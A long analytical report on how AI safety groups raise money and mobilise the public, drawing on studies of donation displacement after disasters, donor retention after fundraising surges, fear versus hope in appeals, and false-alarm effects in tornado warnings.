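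*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that runs accounts from which people donate to any charity they choose. The records cover 4.5 million gifts by more than 100,000 donors to 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals with free help from broadcasters and banks.

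The results looked like the last row of the table. Gifts to the 13 aid charities rose sharply, stayed high for about ten weeks and then returned to normal, with no later dip to cancel the gain. Gifts to all other charities also rose in the first five weeks, but then fell below normal. Over 20 weeks the other charities neither gained nor lost, and total giving went up.

In *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question*, a 2022 interview for the American Economic Association, Sarah Smith, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why other charities gained at first. Some people make all their donations at once, while they have a bank card in hand. But many of the extra gifts came days or weeks later, and she thought the appeal had also reminded people of other charities they supported. She advised charities to keep fundraising afterwards, in case the early gifts were only ones they would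 have received later.

For a charity outside the news, the danger is therefore mostly timing. An AI safety group that launched an appeal two months after a big earthquake might do badly and wrongly conclude that its supporters had lost interest. A group with little money in reserve could have trouble paying salaries during the dip, even if its donations for the whole year were normal.

These donors were not typical, since just over half were among the most generous tenth of British givers. Money in the accounts also can't go back to the donor, so part of the lift may have been money that people had already set aside for charity and gave sooner than they otherwise would have. And "all other charities" is such a large group that a small cause could lose a lot without visibly changing the total.

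In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) used American tax records to study donations after the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. They looked at donors who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, to avoid counting people whose own homes or incomes had suffered. Each death raised these donors' total giving by about $2.2 million, with a standard error of $1.1 million, so the true figure could be close to zero or above $4 million.

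Deryugina and Marx found no significant loss to charities in the donors' own areas. In an earlier draft, they could rule out a loss to these charities of more than 16% of the new giving. But they could not check charities in other states, so if a donor in Alabama skipped her usual gift to an AI safety group in California, their data would not show the loss. The rise in total giving shows only that not all the money for tornado relief came from other causes.

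Political donations may be more vulnerable than charitable ones. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (2020), found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Six weeks may be too short a period to judge by, since some of the political money may have arrived later. The British data would have shown other charities gaining from the appeals if the count had stopped after five weeks. Still, the finding suggests that a foreign disaster could cost AI safety campaigners who raise money for candidates more than it costs a research charity.

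Similar causes may also compete more than dissimilar ones. Brown and Wong found that gifts for the Wenchuan earthquake in China, which struck soon after the Myanmar cyclone, seemed to compete with gifts for Myanmar. If so, a surge of interest in another catastrophic risk, such as pandemics, could draw more donations away from AI safety than a flood would. But this is a guess from a single pair of disasters, and a new pandemic could just as well help AI safety by reminding people that catastrophes happen.

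### Why relief is easier to fund than prevention

AI safety research has a further disadvantage, because it tries to prevent a disaster rather than help people after one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American government spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Politicians therefore have less reason to spend on preparedness, even though each $1 spent on it prevents an estimated $15 or so of future damage, according to the paper's abstract (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, 2021).

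Voters can behave like this without being foolish. Someone whose house has flooded knows whether help arrived, but someone whose house stayed dry can't easily tell whether a new flood wall or a mild winter protected it. This difficulty is worse for AI safety. Floods happen often enough for researchers to estimate what preparation saves, but nobody can calculate a similar figure for a catastrophe that has never happened. If safety research succeeds, sceptics will be able to say there was never any danger.

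Donors also tend to give more to whichever crisis is stirring their emotions at the moment, even when others deserve help as much. The psychologist Michaela Huber and colleagues called this immediacy bias. In one of their experiments, people watched films about several humanitarian crises and then divided money among them, and the crisis they had seen last received a disproportionate share. An experiment like this can't show whether people would later make up the difference to the other crises.

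Immediacy bias depends on fresh emotion, which a frightening report about AI can produce even when there are no victims. An AI safety group could therefore benefit from the bias just after an incident and suffer from it once public attention moved to something else. The preference for relief would put AI safety at a disadvantage even at the height of public attention, because there would still be nobody to rescue.

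News coverage would probably help AI safety less than these findings suggest. After the tsunami, viewers knew that people needed food and shelter and could name several charities that would provide them. A viewer who hears that AI agents have broken into a company's computers sees no one in need and may assume the company will fix the problem. The British appeals also had phone lines, websites and bank branches ready to take donations, and nothing similar exists for AI safety. This fits MIRI's experience in 2023, when enormous publicity brought in very little money.

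The findings on displacement apply better to AI safety, because they don't require it to have victims of its own. When an earthquake is in the news, an AI safety charity is one of the many other causes people might support, and those causes as a group lost little or nothing.

The preference for relief is not absolute either. Britain funded its AI taskforce in 2023 without waiting for a catastrophe, though the institute and summit that followed gave ministers visible results to show voters. A research grant made in a quiet year gives politicians much less to show.

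## Do people who first give in a crisis keep giving?

Most people who first give to a charity during a crisis do not give to it again in the next few years. A surge can still leave the charity much better off, because when there are very many new donors, the small share who keep giving may outnumber all its previous supporters. Results vary widely. The charity behind the most famous fundraising craze of the 2010s was back near its old income within a year, while a civil liberties group that gained members after the 2016 US election still had more than three times its old income seven years later.

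### How many donors give again

Donor retention is the share of one year's donors who give to the same organisation the next year. If 1,000 people give to a charity in 2025 and 430 of them give again in 2026, its retention rate is 43%. Someone who skips 2026 and comes back in 2027 counts as lost.

A retention rate of 43% is about average for American charities. The usual source for such figures is the Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools the gift records of thousands of nonprofits. The records come from companies that sell fundraising software, including Neon One (*What You Can Learn from the Q3 Fundraising Effectiveness Project Report*, 2025). In its summary of the project's results for the end of 2025, Neon One gives an overall retention rate of 43.3%, up from 43.1%.

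New donors are far less likely than the average donor to give again. MonkeyPod, another software vendor, cites the same project in *How to turn first time donors into repeat donors* for a retention rate of 14% among people who first gave in 2024 and 43.6% among repeat donors. These figures don't fit the overall rate of 43.3%, since new donors would have to be only about 1% of all donors to produce that average. The two companies are probably using different definitions. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and Neon One also describes new donors as the weak point.

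*More Money, Fewer Donors*, a marketing newsletter from DJG Marketing that also draws on the project's data, gives the closest figure for monthly donors, an 87% retention rate among people who gave seven or more times in 2024. This probably overstates how many monthly donors keep giving, because it leaves out many of those who quit early. Someone who signs up in January and cancels in April, for example, has made only four gifts.

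Fundraisers expect donors recruited by a disaster to be less likely to give again than other new donors. One fundraiser, quoted in UK Fundraising's *Finding committed donors from disaster responders* (2015), put the difference at "tens of percentage points". The difference can't be that large if 14% of ordinary new donors give again, but it could be at a charity that normally keeps a much larger share.

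The best figures for disaster donors come from the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. Preston (2008), in *Cultivating Loyalty After a Disaster*, reported how many first-time tsunami donors had given again three years later at four American charities:

| Charity | New donors after the tsunami | Gave again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Lutheran World Relief | 60,000 | 25% |
| American Jewish World Service | 35,657 | nearly 26% |
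| Doctors Without Borders | 134,456 | 36.6% |
| Mercy Corps | 76,000 | 46% |

Overall, about 35% of these donors gave again. This isn't comparable with the 14% for new donors in general, because the tsunami donors had three years to make a second gift instead of one. Preston also chose charities with some success in keeping donors, so the typical result was probably lower. After Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017, 17% of the 6,701 new donors around Houston Food Bank later gave to its ordinary work, according to RKD Group, a fundraising agency. The agency calls 10% to 20% normal for disaster donors, but it sells programmes to raise that share.

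Unlike these figures, a study of blood donors compares people who first gave after a disaster with similar people who first gave at a quiet time. *First-time donors responding to a national disaster may be an untapped resource* found that 8.0% of people who first gave blood after an earthquake returned within a year, compared with 13.0% of ordinary first-time donors. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the earthquake donors' odds of returning were about half those of the ordinary donors. Giving blood takes time and involves a needle, so these rates may be a poor guide to how often people who give money return, but fundraisers also expect crisis donors to be less likely to give again.

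A small organisation can still grow a lot when only a small share of its new donors give again. American Jewish World Service had about 4,890 donors in the year before the tsunami. Roughly 9,200 of its new donors gave again, nearly twice that number. Its budget rose from $7.1 million in 2003 to about $31 million by the start of 2008.

### After the surge

Yearly accounts show more than retention rates do, because they include everything an organisation received after the surge. The table covers the national office of the ALS Association, an American charity for people with a fatal nerve disease, and the membership arm of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends civil rights in court and lobbies for them. The figures come from tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Assn* and *American Civil Liberties Union Inc*. The surge year ended in January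 2015 for the ALS Association and in March 2017 for the ACLU.

| | ALS income ($m) | ALS spending ($m) | ACLU income ($m) | ACLU spending ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 24.0 | 21.2 | 42.8 | 38.6 |
| Surge year | 138.3 | 39.1 | 155.8 | 66.4 |
| 1 year after | 25.6 | 35.5 | 144.4 | 109.6 |
| 2 years after | 30.9 | 35.0 | 139.1 | 145.9 |
| 3 years after | 24.7 | 37.8 | 140.4 | 144.5 |
| 4 years after | 27.1 | 34.9 | 171.0 | 155.5 |
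| 5 years after | 37.0 | 41.8 | 162.2 | 162.9 |
| 6 years after | 35.1 | 38.4 | 146.7 | 174.5 |
| 7 years after | 39.8 | 44.9 | 142.7 | 143.6 |

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads and challenged their friends to do the same or give money to fight ALS. The Ice Bucket Challenge brought the cause sudden and enormous attention, as a crisis might, though the disease was no worse than the year before. It raised $115 million for the ALS Association's national office. Active donors rose from 1 million to 4 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Refilling The Ice Bucket*. Before the challenge, the typical donor was middle-aged and often had a personal connection to the disease. Afterward, the largest group was aged 18 to 34, and many of them may not have known what ALS was.

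Very little of that giving continued. If donors had given 14% of the money again the next year, in line with the rate for new donors, income would have been about $16 million higher than in the year before the challenge. It was only $1.6 million higher. The association tried to make the challenge an annual event, but the August 2015 challenge had raised just $500,000 by late that month, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a Second Go-Around, Response to ‘Ice-Bucket Challenge’ Is Muted* (2015).

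Whether normal income ended higher depends on which earlier years are used for comparison. The ALS Association compares an average of $20.2 million a year in the four years before the challenge with $28.4 million in the four years after. Tax filings put the later average slightly lower, at $27.1 million, which is still a rise of a third. But income had already reached $24.0 million in the year before the challenge, and about $2.2 million a year of the later income came from investments, much of it presumably earned on money the challenge had raised. Without that investment income, the gain over the year before the challenge is at most about 8%. Income rose substantially from the fifth year, but a rise that late is hard to attribute to the challenge.

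The Ice Bucket Challenge was more valuable to the ALS Association as a single large sum than as a source of repeat donors. Few of the donors came back, but one summer's donations supported a larger research programme for years. The association doubled its operating budget and spent more than it received in every later year in the table, mainly on research and clinics. Its net assets fell from $119.8 million in January 2015 to $90.4 million four years later. Yearly research funding rose by 187%, according to an independent evaluation described in the association's *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019).

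After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, the ACLU's membership grew from 400,000 to 1.84 million in 15 months, and it raised $120 million online in one year, compared with the usual $3–5 million, according to Fortune (2018). The money paid for 170 legal actions related to Trump (Nonprofit Quarterly, *The Amazing Expanding ACLU*, 2018). The ACLU's *Annual Report 2018* also describes a programme to organise members as activists, help for its state branches, and campaigns on ten ballot measures, eight of which it won.

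The ACLU's membership arm and tax-deductible foundation together raised $300 million in the surge year, almost three times their usual total, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years Later, Fundraising’s ‘Trump Bump’ May Have Stopped Growing* (2019). The next year they raised $230 million, still about twice the usual total. These early totals don't show much about retention, because Trump was still in office and each new policy brought new donors as well as renewals.

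The years after Donald Trump left office in January 2021 are a better test. The income of the ACLU's membership arm fell by 17% between the year to March 2021 and the year to March 2024. Over a longer period, audited accounts show that gifts from existing members rose from $21.4 million in the year to March 2014, according to the ACLU, to $93.3 million in the year to March 2024, according to ACLU's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). Gifts from new members rose much less, from $4.1 million to $5.8 million. Most of the lasting gain therefore came from people who renewed. Many of them may have joined after 2016, so these totals don't give a retention rate for the original surge, but the ACLU did keep a much larger membership through a quieter period.

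Trump's return to the presidency brought another surge. ACLU's *Form 990* (2026) shows that the membership arm spent $185.6 million and had a surplus of $36.5 million in the year to March 2025. Its income was therefore about $222 million, 56% more than the year before.

Abortion funds are mostly local American charities that help people pay for an abortion and the journey to a clinic. Donations to them surged after June 2022, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion. The funds used the money to help more patients, many of whom now had to travel to another state. Donations then fell while the need stayed high, and some funds had to ration their help. The money was spread over dozens of organisations, so no single set of accounts shows whether their normal income ended up higher than before the ruling.

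A continuing threat may help keep donors, but it isn't always enough. ALS donors had answered a friend's dare and then had nothing more to respond to. ACLU members had joined to oppose a president who remained in office for four years. Abortion bans also remained, yet donations to abortion funds fell from their peak. The ACLU also had a well-known name, a large fundraising staff and a regular supply of court cases to report to its members. A group that raised money after an AI break-in could point to a continuing danger, but it would probably have few of the ACLU's other advantages.

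### What a new donor is worth over time

An organisation can estimate the total a group of new donors will give by dividing what they give in the first year by one minus their retention rate. If the group gives *A* dollars in its first year and has a retention rate of *r*, it gives *Ar* in the second year, *Ar*² in the third, and so on, which adds up to *A* / (1 − *r*).

Suppose an AI safety charity could recruit either 1,000 people who each give $100 after an alarming incident or 300 people who each give $15 a month. In this invented example, the incident donors have an annual retention rate of 20%, so they would eventually give $100,000 / 0.8, or $125,000. The monthly donors would give only $54,000 in their first year, but at 80% retention they would eventually give $54,000 / 0.2, or $270,000.

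| | 1,000 incident donors | 300 monthly donors |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100,000 | $54,000 |
| Year 2 | $20,000 | $43,200 |
| Year 3 | $4,000 | $34,560 |
| Year 4 | $800 | $27,648 |
| Year 5 | $160 | $22,118 |
| All later years | $40 | $88,474 |
| Total | $125,000 | $270,000 |

The monthly donors don't overtake the incident donors until the third year. A charity with an urgent expense might reasonably prefer the incident donors, and so might one that doubts it will exist in five years, since a third of the monthly donors' value comes after that.

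The formula assumes that retention and gift size stay constant, that money in ten years is as useful as money today, and that recruiting donors costs nothing. It also leaves out people who stop giving and later return, although they gave about 15% of the money raised in early 2026, according to NonProfit PRO's *Repeat and Recaptured Donors Power Growth on a Shrinking Donor Base*.

Using real retention rates barely changes the total from the incident donors. If 14% of them give again in the second year, and 43.6% of those who remain do so in each year after that, the total is about $124,800. For the monthly donors, a retention rate of 87% would raise the total to about $415,000. Their retention would have to fall to 57% for the two groups to be worth the same. Discounting later donations by 5% a year reduces the monthly donors' total to $225,000 and barely changes the incident donors' total.

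Recruitment costs could matter more. RKD Group reports that Houston Food Bank's campaign spent $53,500 on finding donors during the hurricane, or about $8 for each new donor. People are eager to give during a disaster, and a charity might have to spend many times as much in an ordinary year to find someone willing to give every month. The number of donors matters too. An incident that brought in 2,160 donors instead of 1,000 would match the 300 monthly donors, and a big news story can bring in far more.

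A charity may also be able to turn some incident donors into monthly ones. In the example, all the repeat gifts from 1,000 incident donors are worth $25,000. A donor who gives $15 a month is worth $900, so if 28 of the 1,000 signed up, they would be worth $25,200.

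## Do threatening appeals work better than hopeful ones?

Experiments have not shown that threatening appeals raise more money than hopeful ones. Frightening messages can change opinions, persuade people to look after their own health and encourage them to share information online. They seem much less effective at getting people to do things that take effort, and in one experiment a hopeful letter collected more signatures. Warnings about human extinction from AI have motivated the public less than warnings about more familiar harms. No published experiment appears to have measured whether threatening or hopeful messages bring in more donations to an AI safety organisation.

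### Money and signatures

The most direct comparison comes from a mail campaign by the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion rights group. For *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick (2004) worked with the group to send 9,000 women, all registered Democrats, one of three letters chosen at random. One letter warned that powerful members of Congress were trying to ban nearly all abortions, another reported that powerful members were trying to remove restrictions on abortion, and the control letter had neither passage. All three asked for money and enclosed a postcard urging President Clinton to support abortion rights, which the reader could sign and return.

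About 7,700 letters reached their addresses, split almost evenly between the three versions.

| Letter | Gave money | Returned the postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 people (0.23%) | 28 people (1.08%) |
| Threat | 11 people (0.43%) | 23 people (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 10 people (0.39%) | 39 people (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased the number of donations and opportunity did not, but the threat letter brought in only one more donor than the opportunity letter. They compared each letter with a control letter, and only the threat letter, with 11 donors to the control's 6, passed their rather lenient statistical test. Under a stricter two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The postcard result is firmer, because chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 39 and 23 postcards only about one time in twenty.

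Miller and Krosnick suggested that people choose the action that seems most useful at the time. Readers who learn of a hostile bill may send money because they think a lobbying group has the best chance of stopping it, while readers who learn of a friendly bill may sign the postcard because they feel a sympathetic president only needs encouragement. Good news can also make a donation seem unnecessary, because other people are already doing the work. If this is right, an AI safety group with a promising bill in Congress might find it easier to collect signatures than money. But Miller and Krosnick proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they had expected the threat letter to do better on both measures.

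Experiments with ordinary charities also found no clear advantage for fear over hope. The psychologist Arvid Erlandsson and colleagues reported in 2018 that people liked positive appeals, which show the good a gift can do, better than negative ones, which show the suffering that will continue without it. But the negative appeals were at least as good at getting people to donate. A charity that chose its appeals by asking supporters which ones they liked could easily pick the less effective ones.

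The choice between fear and hope may also matter less than other features of an appeal. In a 2022 review of meta-analyses on giving, Alexander Saeri and colleagues found the best evidence for focusing on an individual beneficiary, making donations visible to others, explaining what a gift achieves and offering a tax deduction. An AI safety charity can usually do the last three but will struggle with the first because it has no victims to help.

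Political campaigns have tested positive and negative messages on voters, and again neither has clearly worked better. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson note that dozens of studies of negative advertising have found effects ranging from lower to higher turnout. More recent field experiments on getting people to vote have found little difference between negative and positive messages. Mann and his colleagues also warn that people's intentions tend to be weakly related to what they do. This is a problem for research on frightening messages, which often measures intentions.

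### What fear does when people can protect themselves

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people by stressing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

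The size of the effect varied with the content of the message and the action it recommended:

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Assured people that they could act or that acting would work | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Recommended a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommended a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| Stressed both how severe the harm was and the reader's own risk | 0.39 |
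| Stressed only how severe the harm was | 0.23 |
| Stressed neither | 0.12 |

In the meta-analysis, fear messages without any assurance still worked, but only about half as well as those with it. This doesn't support the claim, often made by communication experts, that fear backfires unless the message also offers a remedy. The difference is less certain than it looks because it mostly comes from comparing separate studies, and the studies with reassuring messages may have differed in other ways too.

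Making a message more frightening seemed to help only up to a point. In 21 samples that compared moderate with high levels of fear, the high-fear messages did no better on average, though the estimate was imprecise enough to allow for a modest gain or loss.

These findings compare more fear with less, so they can't show that fear works better than hope. They also come mostly from health campaigns (202 of the 248 samples). Someone who gets vaccinated after reading a frightening leaflet protects herself and can see how. But a $50 donation to an AI safety group barely changes the donor's own risk, so the group can't honestly offer her the same assurance. It can describe what earlier donations paid for. Redwood Research, for example, could tell donors that OpenAI called it in after the break-in at Hugging Face.

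The result for single actions suggests that fear may work better for winning a first gift than for recruiting monthly donors, who often give much more over time. But this extrapolates from health advice, and signing up for monthly payments is itself a single action.

Another likely weakness of extinction warnings is that a reader may not feel personally in danger, even though no harm could be more severe. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals stressing only severity had a positive effect on attitudes and intentions, but the effect on behaviour may have been zero. Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour.

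Some political scientists worry about fear more than these averages seem to justify. Cruz Nichols, who studies political activism among Latino Americans, argues that threats sometimes immobilise people by making them feel less able to respond. In a summary of her work for the Center for Political Studies (2016), she recommended pairing a warning with a policy that people can help to achieve. Her advice fits the finding that assurances make fear appeals stronger, even if fear on its own rarely backfires.

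### Sharing a message and working for a cause

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024), the largest test of climate messages, covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers tested 11 messages and exercises against a control group that read a passage from a literary text. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information and, as a more demanding action, willingness to work on a tedious task that planted trees.

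People in the tree-planting task searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one real tree, up to eight, and people could stop whenever they liked. The task measured how much boring work someone would do for the climate, which is closer to volunteering than to answering a survey.

A gloomy message designed to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Neither it nor any of the other ten approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Effects on opinion were small. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%. Having people write a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%.

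A fairly hopeful message also failed to produce effort, as gloomy ones had. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) reports that an appeal to work together reduced tree planting. People who had just finished an exercise may have had less patience for a boring task, whatever the exercise's mood. However, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) found that effort increased after interventions that made climate change feel closer or challenged people's tendency to defend existing social arrangements.

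The sharing results matter to AI safety groups because some have invested in online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining how AI could wipe out humankind. A frightening video might spread widely, as the gloomy climate message probably would have, but its share count would be a poor guide to how many viewers later donated or volunteered.

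Opinion change may be just as poor a guide to action. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI chatbots tried to persuade participants to change their views and to take real actions, including signing petitions and donating to charity. The chatbots raised the rate of petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes were not correlated with their effects on behaviour. A group that wants donations should therefore measure donations, because a message that changes opinions in a survey may not raise money in a fundraising email.

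### Extinction or harms closer to home

AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to tell the public that AI could kill everyone. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case against leading with extinction. They accept that the danger is real. Their objection is that talking about it has failed to build a movement, and they give three psychological reasons:

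- Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believed.
- People underestimate how quickly something that keeps doubling will grow, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships instead. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor the British safety summit had produced a similar rise. A campaign about children and chatbots could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help to prevent a catastrophe.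 They admit that it might instead produce only age limits on chatbots.

The psychological part of the case is weaker than the practical part. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the three barriers apply to AI. The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect their self-esteem and their view of the world when reminded that they will die. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions and found no support for any of them. Those tests were mostly about health advice and covered somewhat different questions, so they give reason to doubt the claim about AI but don't refute it.

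Nuclear war is a difficult case for the argument, because fear of it did mobilise large numbers of people. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that depicted a nuclear attack and affected public opinion. They explain its effect by noting that people at the time knew about Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation fits Europe and Japan better than the film's American audience, most of whom had never seen a bombed city. Still, it suggests that a real disaster, even a distant one, can make the danger described in a later warning easier to imagine.

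To test their advice, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last, though existential risk ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

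The survey is useful evidence about which messages Americans find compelling, but only weak evidence about what they would do. Its rankings can't show how much any message would accomplish, because one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act, and the respondents didn't sign or give anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written on a theme. An odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have averaged zero, neither liked nor disliked.

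Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, had claimed that virtually no experimental research existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance. In its March 2026 randomised trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the organisation then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of any harm tested.

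More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, so at least some of the willingness was genuine. That figure combines participants who read different messages, so it doesn't show how many signatures the extinction message produced. The index may also exaggerate the gaps between messages. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled their results, in which case a score of 14 would not mean that extinction was one-seventh as effective as environmental harm.

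Extinction did badly in both tests, but the themes that did well differed. Jobs came first in the American survey but well behind environmental harms in the British trial. The difference could come from the country, the method or the list of options, since the American survey had no environmental theme. Another possible explanation is that people worry about their jobs without seeing what they could do politically. Participants in the American focus groups cared a lot about work but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

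Yet another message came first when the measure was whether people saw AI as a threat. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a protest in London, mentions research by Social Change Lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to have that effect. So the message that alarms people most is not always the one that gets them to act.

Both tests took place before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so participants who read about AI escaping human control had few real examples to think of. The break-in killed nobody and was far from an extinction event, but it made one part of the scenario less hypothetical. A new trial might find that warnings about loss of control work better than they did in 2025, at least while people remember the incident.

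### The case for stating the danger plainly

Groups that put extinction first reply that their aims make sense only if people understand the danger. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* asks the public to support a ban on developing superintelligence. A voter worried about her job or her electricity bill may want retraining, compensation or a data centre built elsewhere, but she has no obvious reason to support a worldwide ban on a technology that doesn't yet exist. The page also states the danger, says a ban can prevent it and gives the reader something to do, much as research on fear appeals would recommend.

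PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, instead argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* for a focused group of supporters who are ready before a policy window opens. It thinks such a group could form quickly enough to make a difference. A message that doesn't move most people could still help build this group if it strongly motivates a few, but their responses would have little effect on an average across thousands of survey respondents.

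PauseAI describes its London protest of February 2026, which drew about 300 people, as the largest on AI safety to date. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition is much easier than marching. Even so, the extinction message had probably not reached a mass audience willing to act on it.

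The message has done better with people campaigners meet in person. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Nobody knows how many would have agreed after a milder pitch. But a politician in a half-hour meeting can ask questions and hear the reasons, while a survey respondent sees a sentence or two.

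Most of the donors MIRI surveyed had come to it through long blog posts. This doesn't show whether warning of extinction works better than other messages, but it suggests that a frank and detailed case can attract large gifts from a small audience.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common objection that talking about extinction distracts the public from those problems. Campaigners can therefore raise both subjects without much fear that one will crowd out the other.

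The dispute may also be partly about style. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Campaigners could focus on an identifiable person whether the story is about a catastrophe or a lost job. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style, so vivid writing may not remove all of the difference between the two kinds of story.

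For a campaign that needs large numbers of ordinary people, the evidence favours emphasising harms closer to their everyday lives. This evidence is much less useful for choosing a fundraising message, because people who take extinction seriously may be fewer but give far more.

### Testing the question with real gifts

An AI safety group could find out which kind of appeal works better on its own supporters by randomly sending each of them a threatening or a hopeful version and counting the gifts. Trippenbach and colleagues list donation records among the kinds of evidence that would be better than their own. The main obstacle is the number of people required. If a group wrote to strangers and got the same response rates as NARAL's threat and opportunity letters, 0.43% and 0.39%, it would need to send more than 300,000 copies of each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

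A test on existing supporters would be much easier because more of them give. Detecting a difference between a 5% and a 6% response rate would take about 8,000 people per version. That is still far more than the few hundred donors a group like MIRI had in 2015. Several groups could run the same test and pool their results if they agreed on the two messages beforehand. They would also need to follow the new donors for at least a year, because the appeal that brings in the most gifts at first may not bring in the most repeat donors.

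## Do repeated warnings lose their force?

Repeated warnings can lose their force, but less predictably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because researchers can count the false alarms. Places with more false alarms have had more tornado deaths, but surveys have produced conflicting results on whether people there are less likely to take shelter. In 2025, after a disappointing AI product, critics loudly accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf, though few of the advocates' specific forecasts had failed.

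### Tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect, or false-alarm effect, is the idea that people are less likely to believe a warning if no harm followed the previous one. Tornado warnings are a good test of it because the US National Weather Service issues so many, and it soon becomes clear whether each one was right. About three-quarters are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appeared in the warned area while the warning was in force. An area's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that are false alarms.

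Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the US where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms. After allowing for other differences, such as how strong the tornadoes were and how much notice people had, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries where the false-alarm share was one standard deviation higher. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so the Weather Service probably couldn't save lives just by warning more often.

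For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within a month of 17 weather events, most of them tornadoes. They asked whether people had done anything to protect themselves, which casualty figures don't show. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. Only about 11% of the households took part, and the researchers urged caution about the result.

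In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. If the odds of acting do fall as the false-alarm ratio rises, their figures suggest a drop of no more than about 6% for a ten-point difference. Of those surveyed, 58% agreed that false alarms would make them more likely to listen to later warnings, and 38% that false alarms would make them more likely to second-guess them. These answers depend on people's memory and their opinion of themselves, so they may be too flattering.

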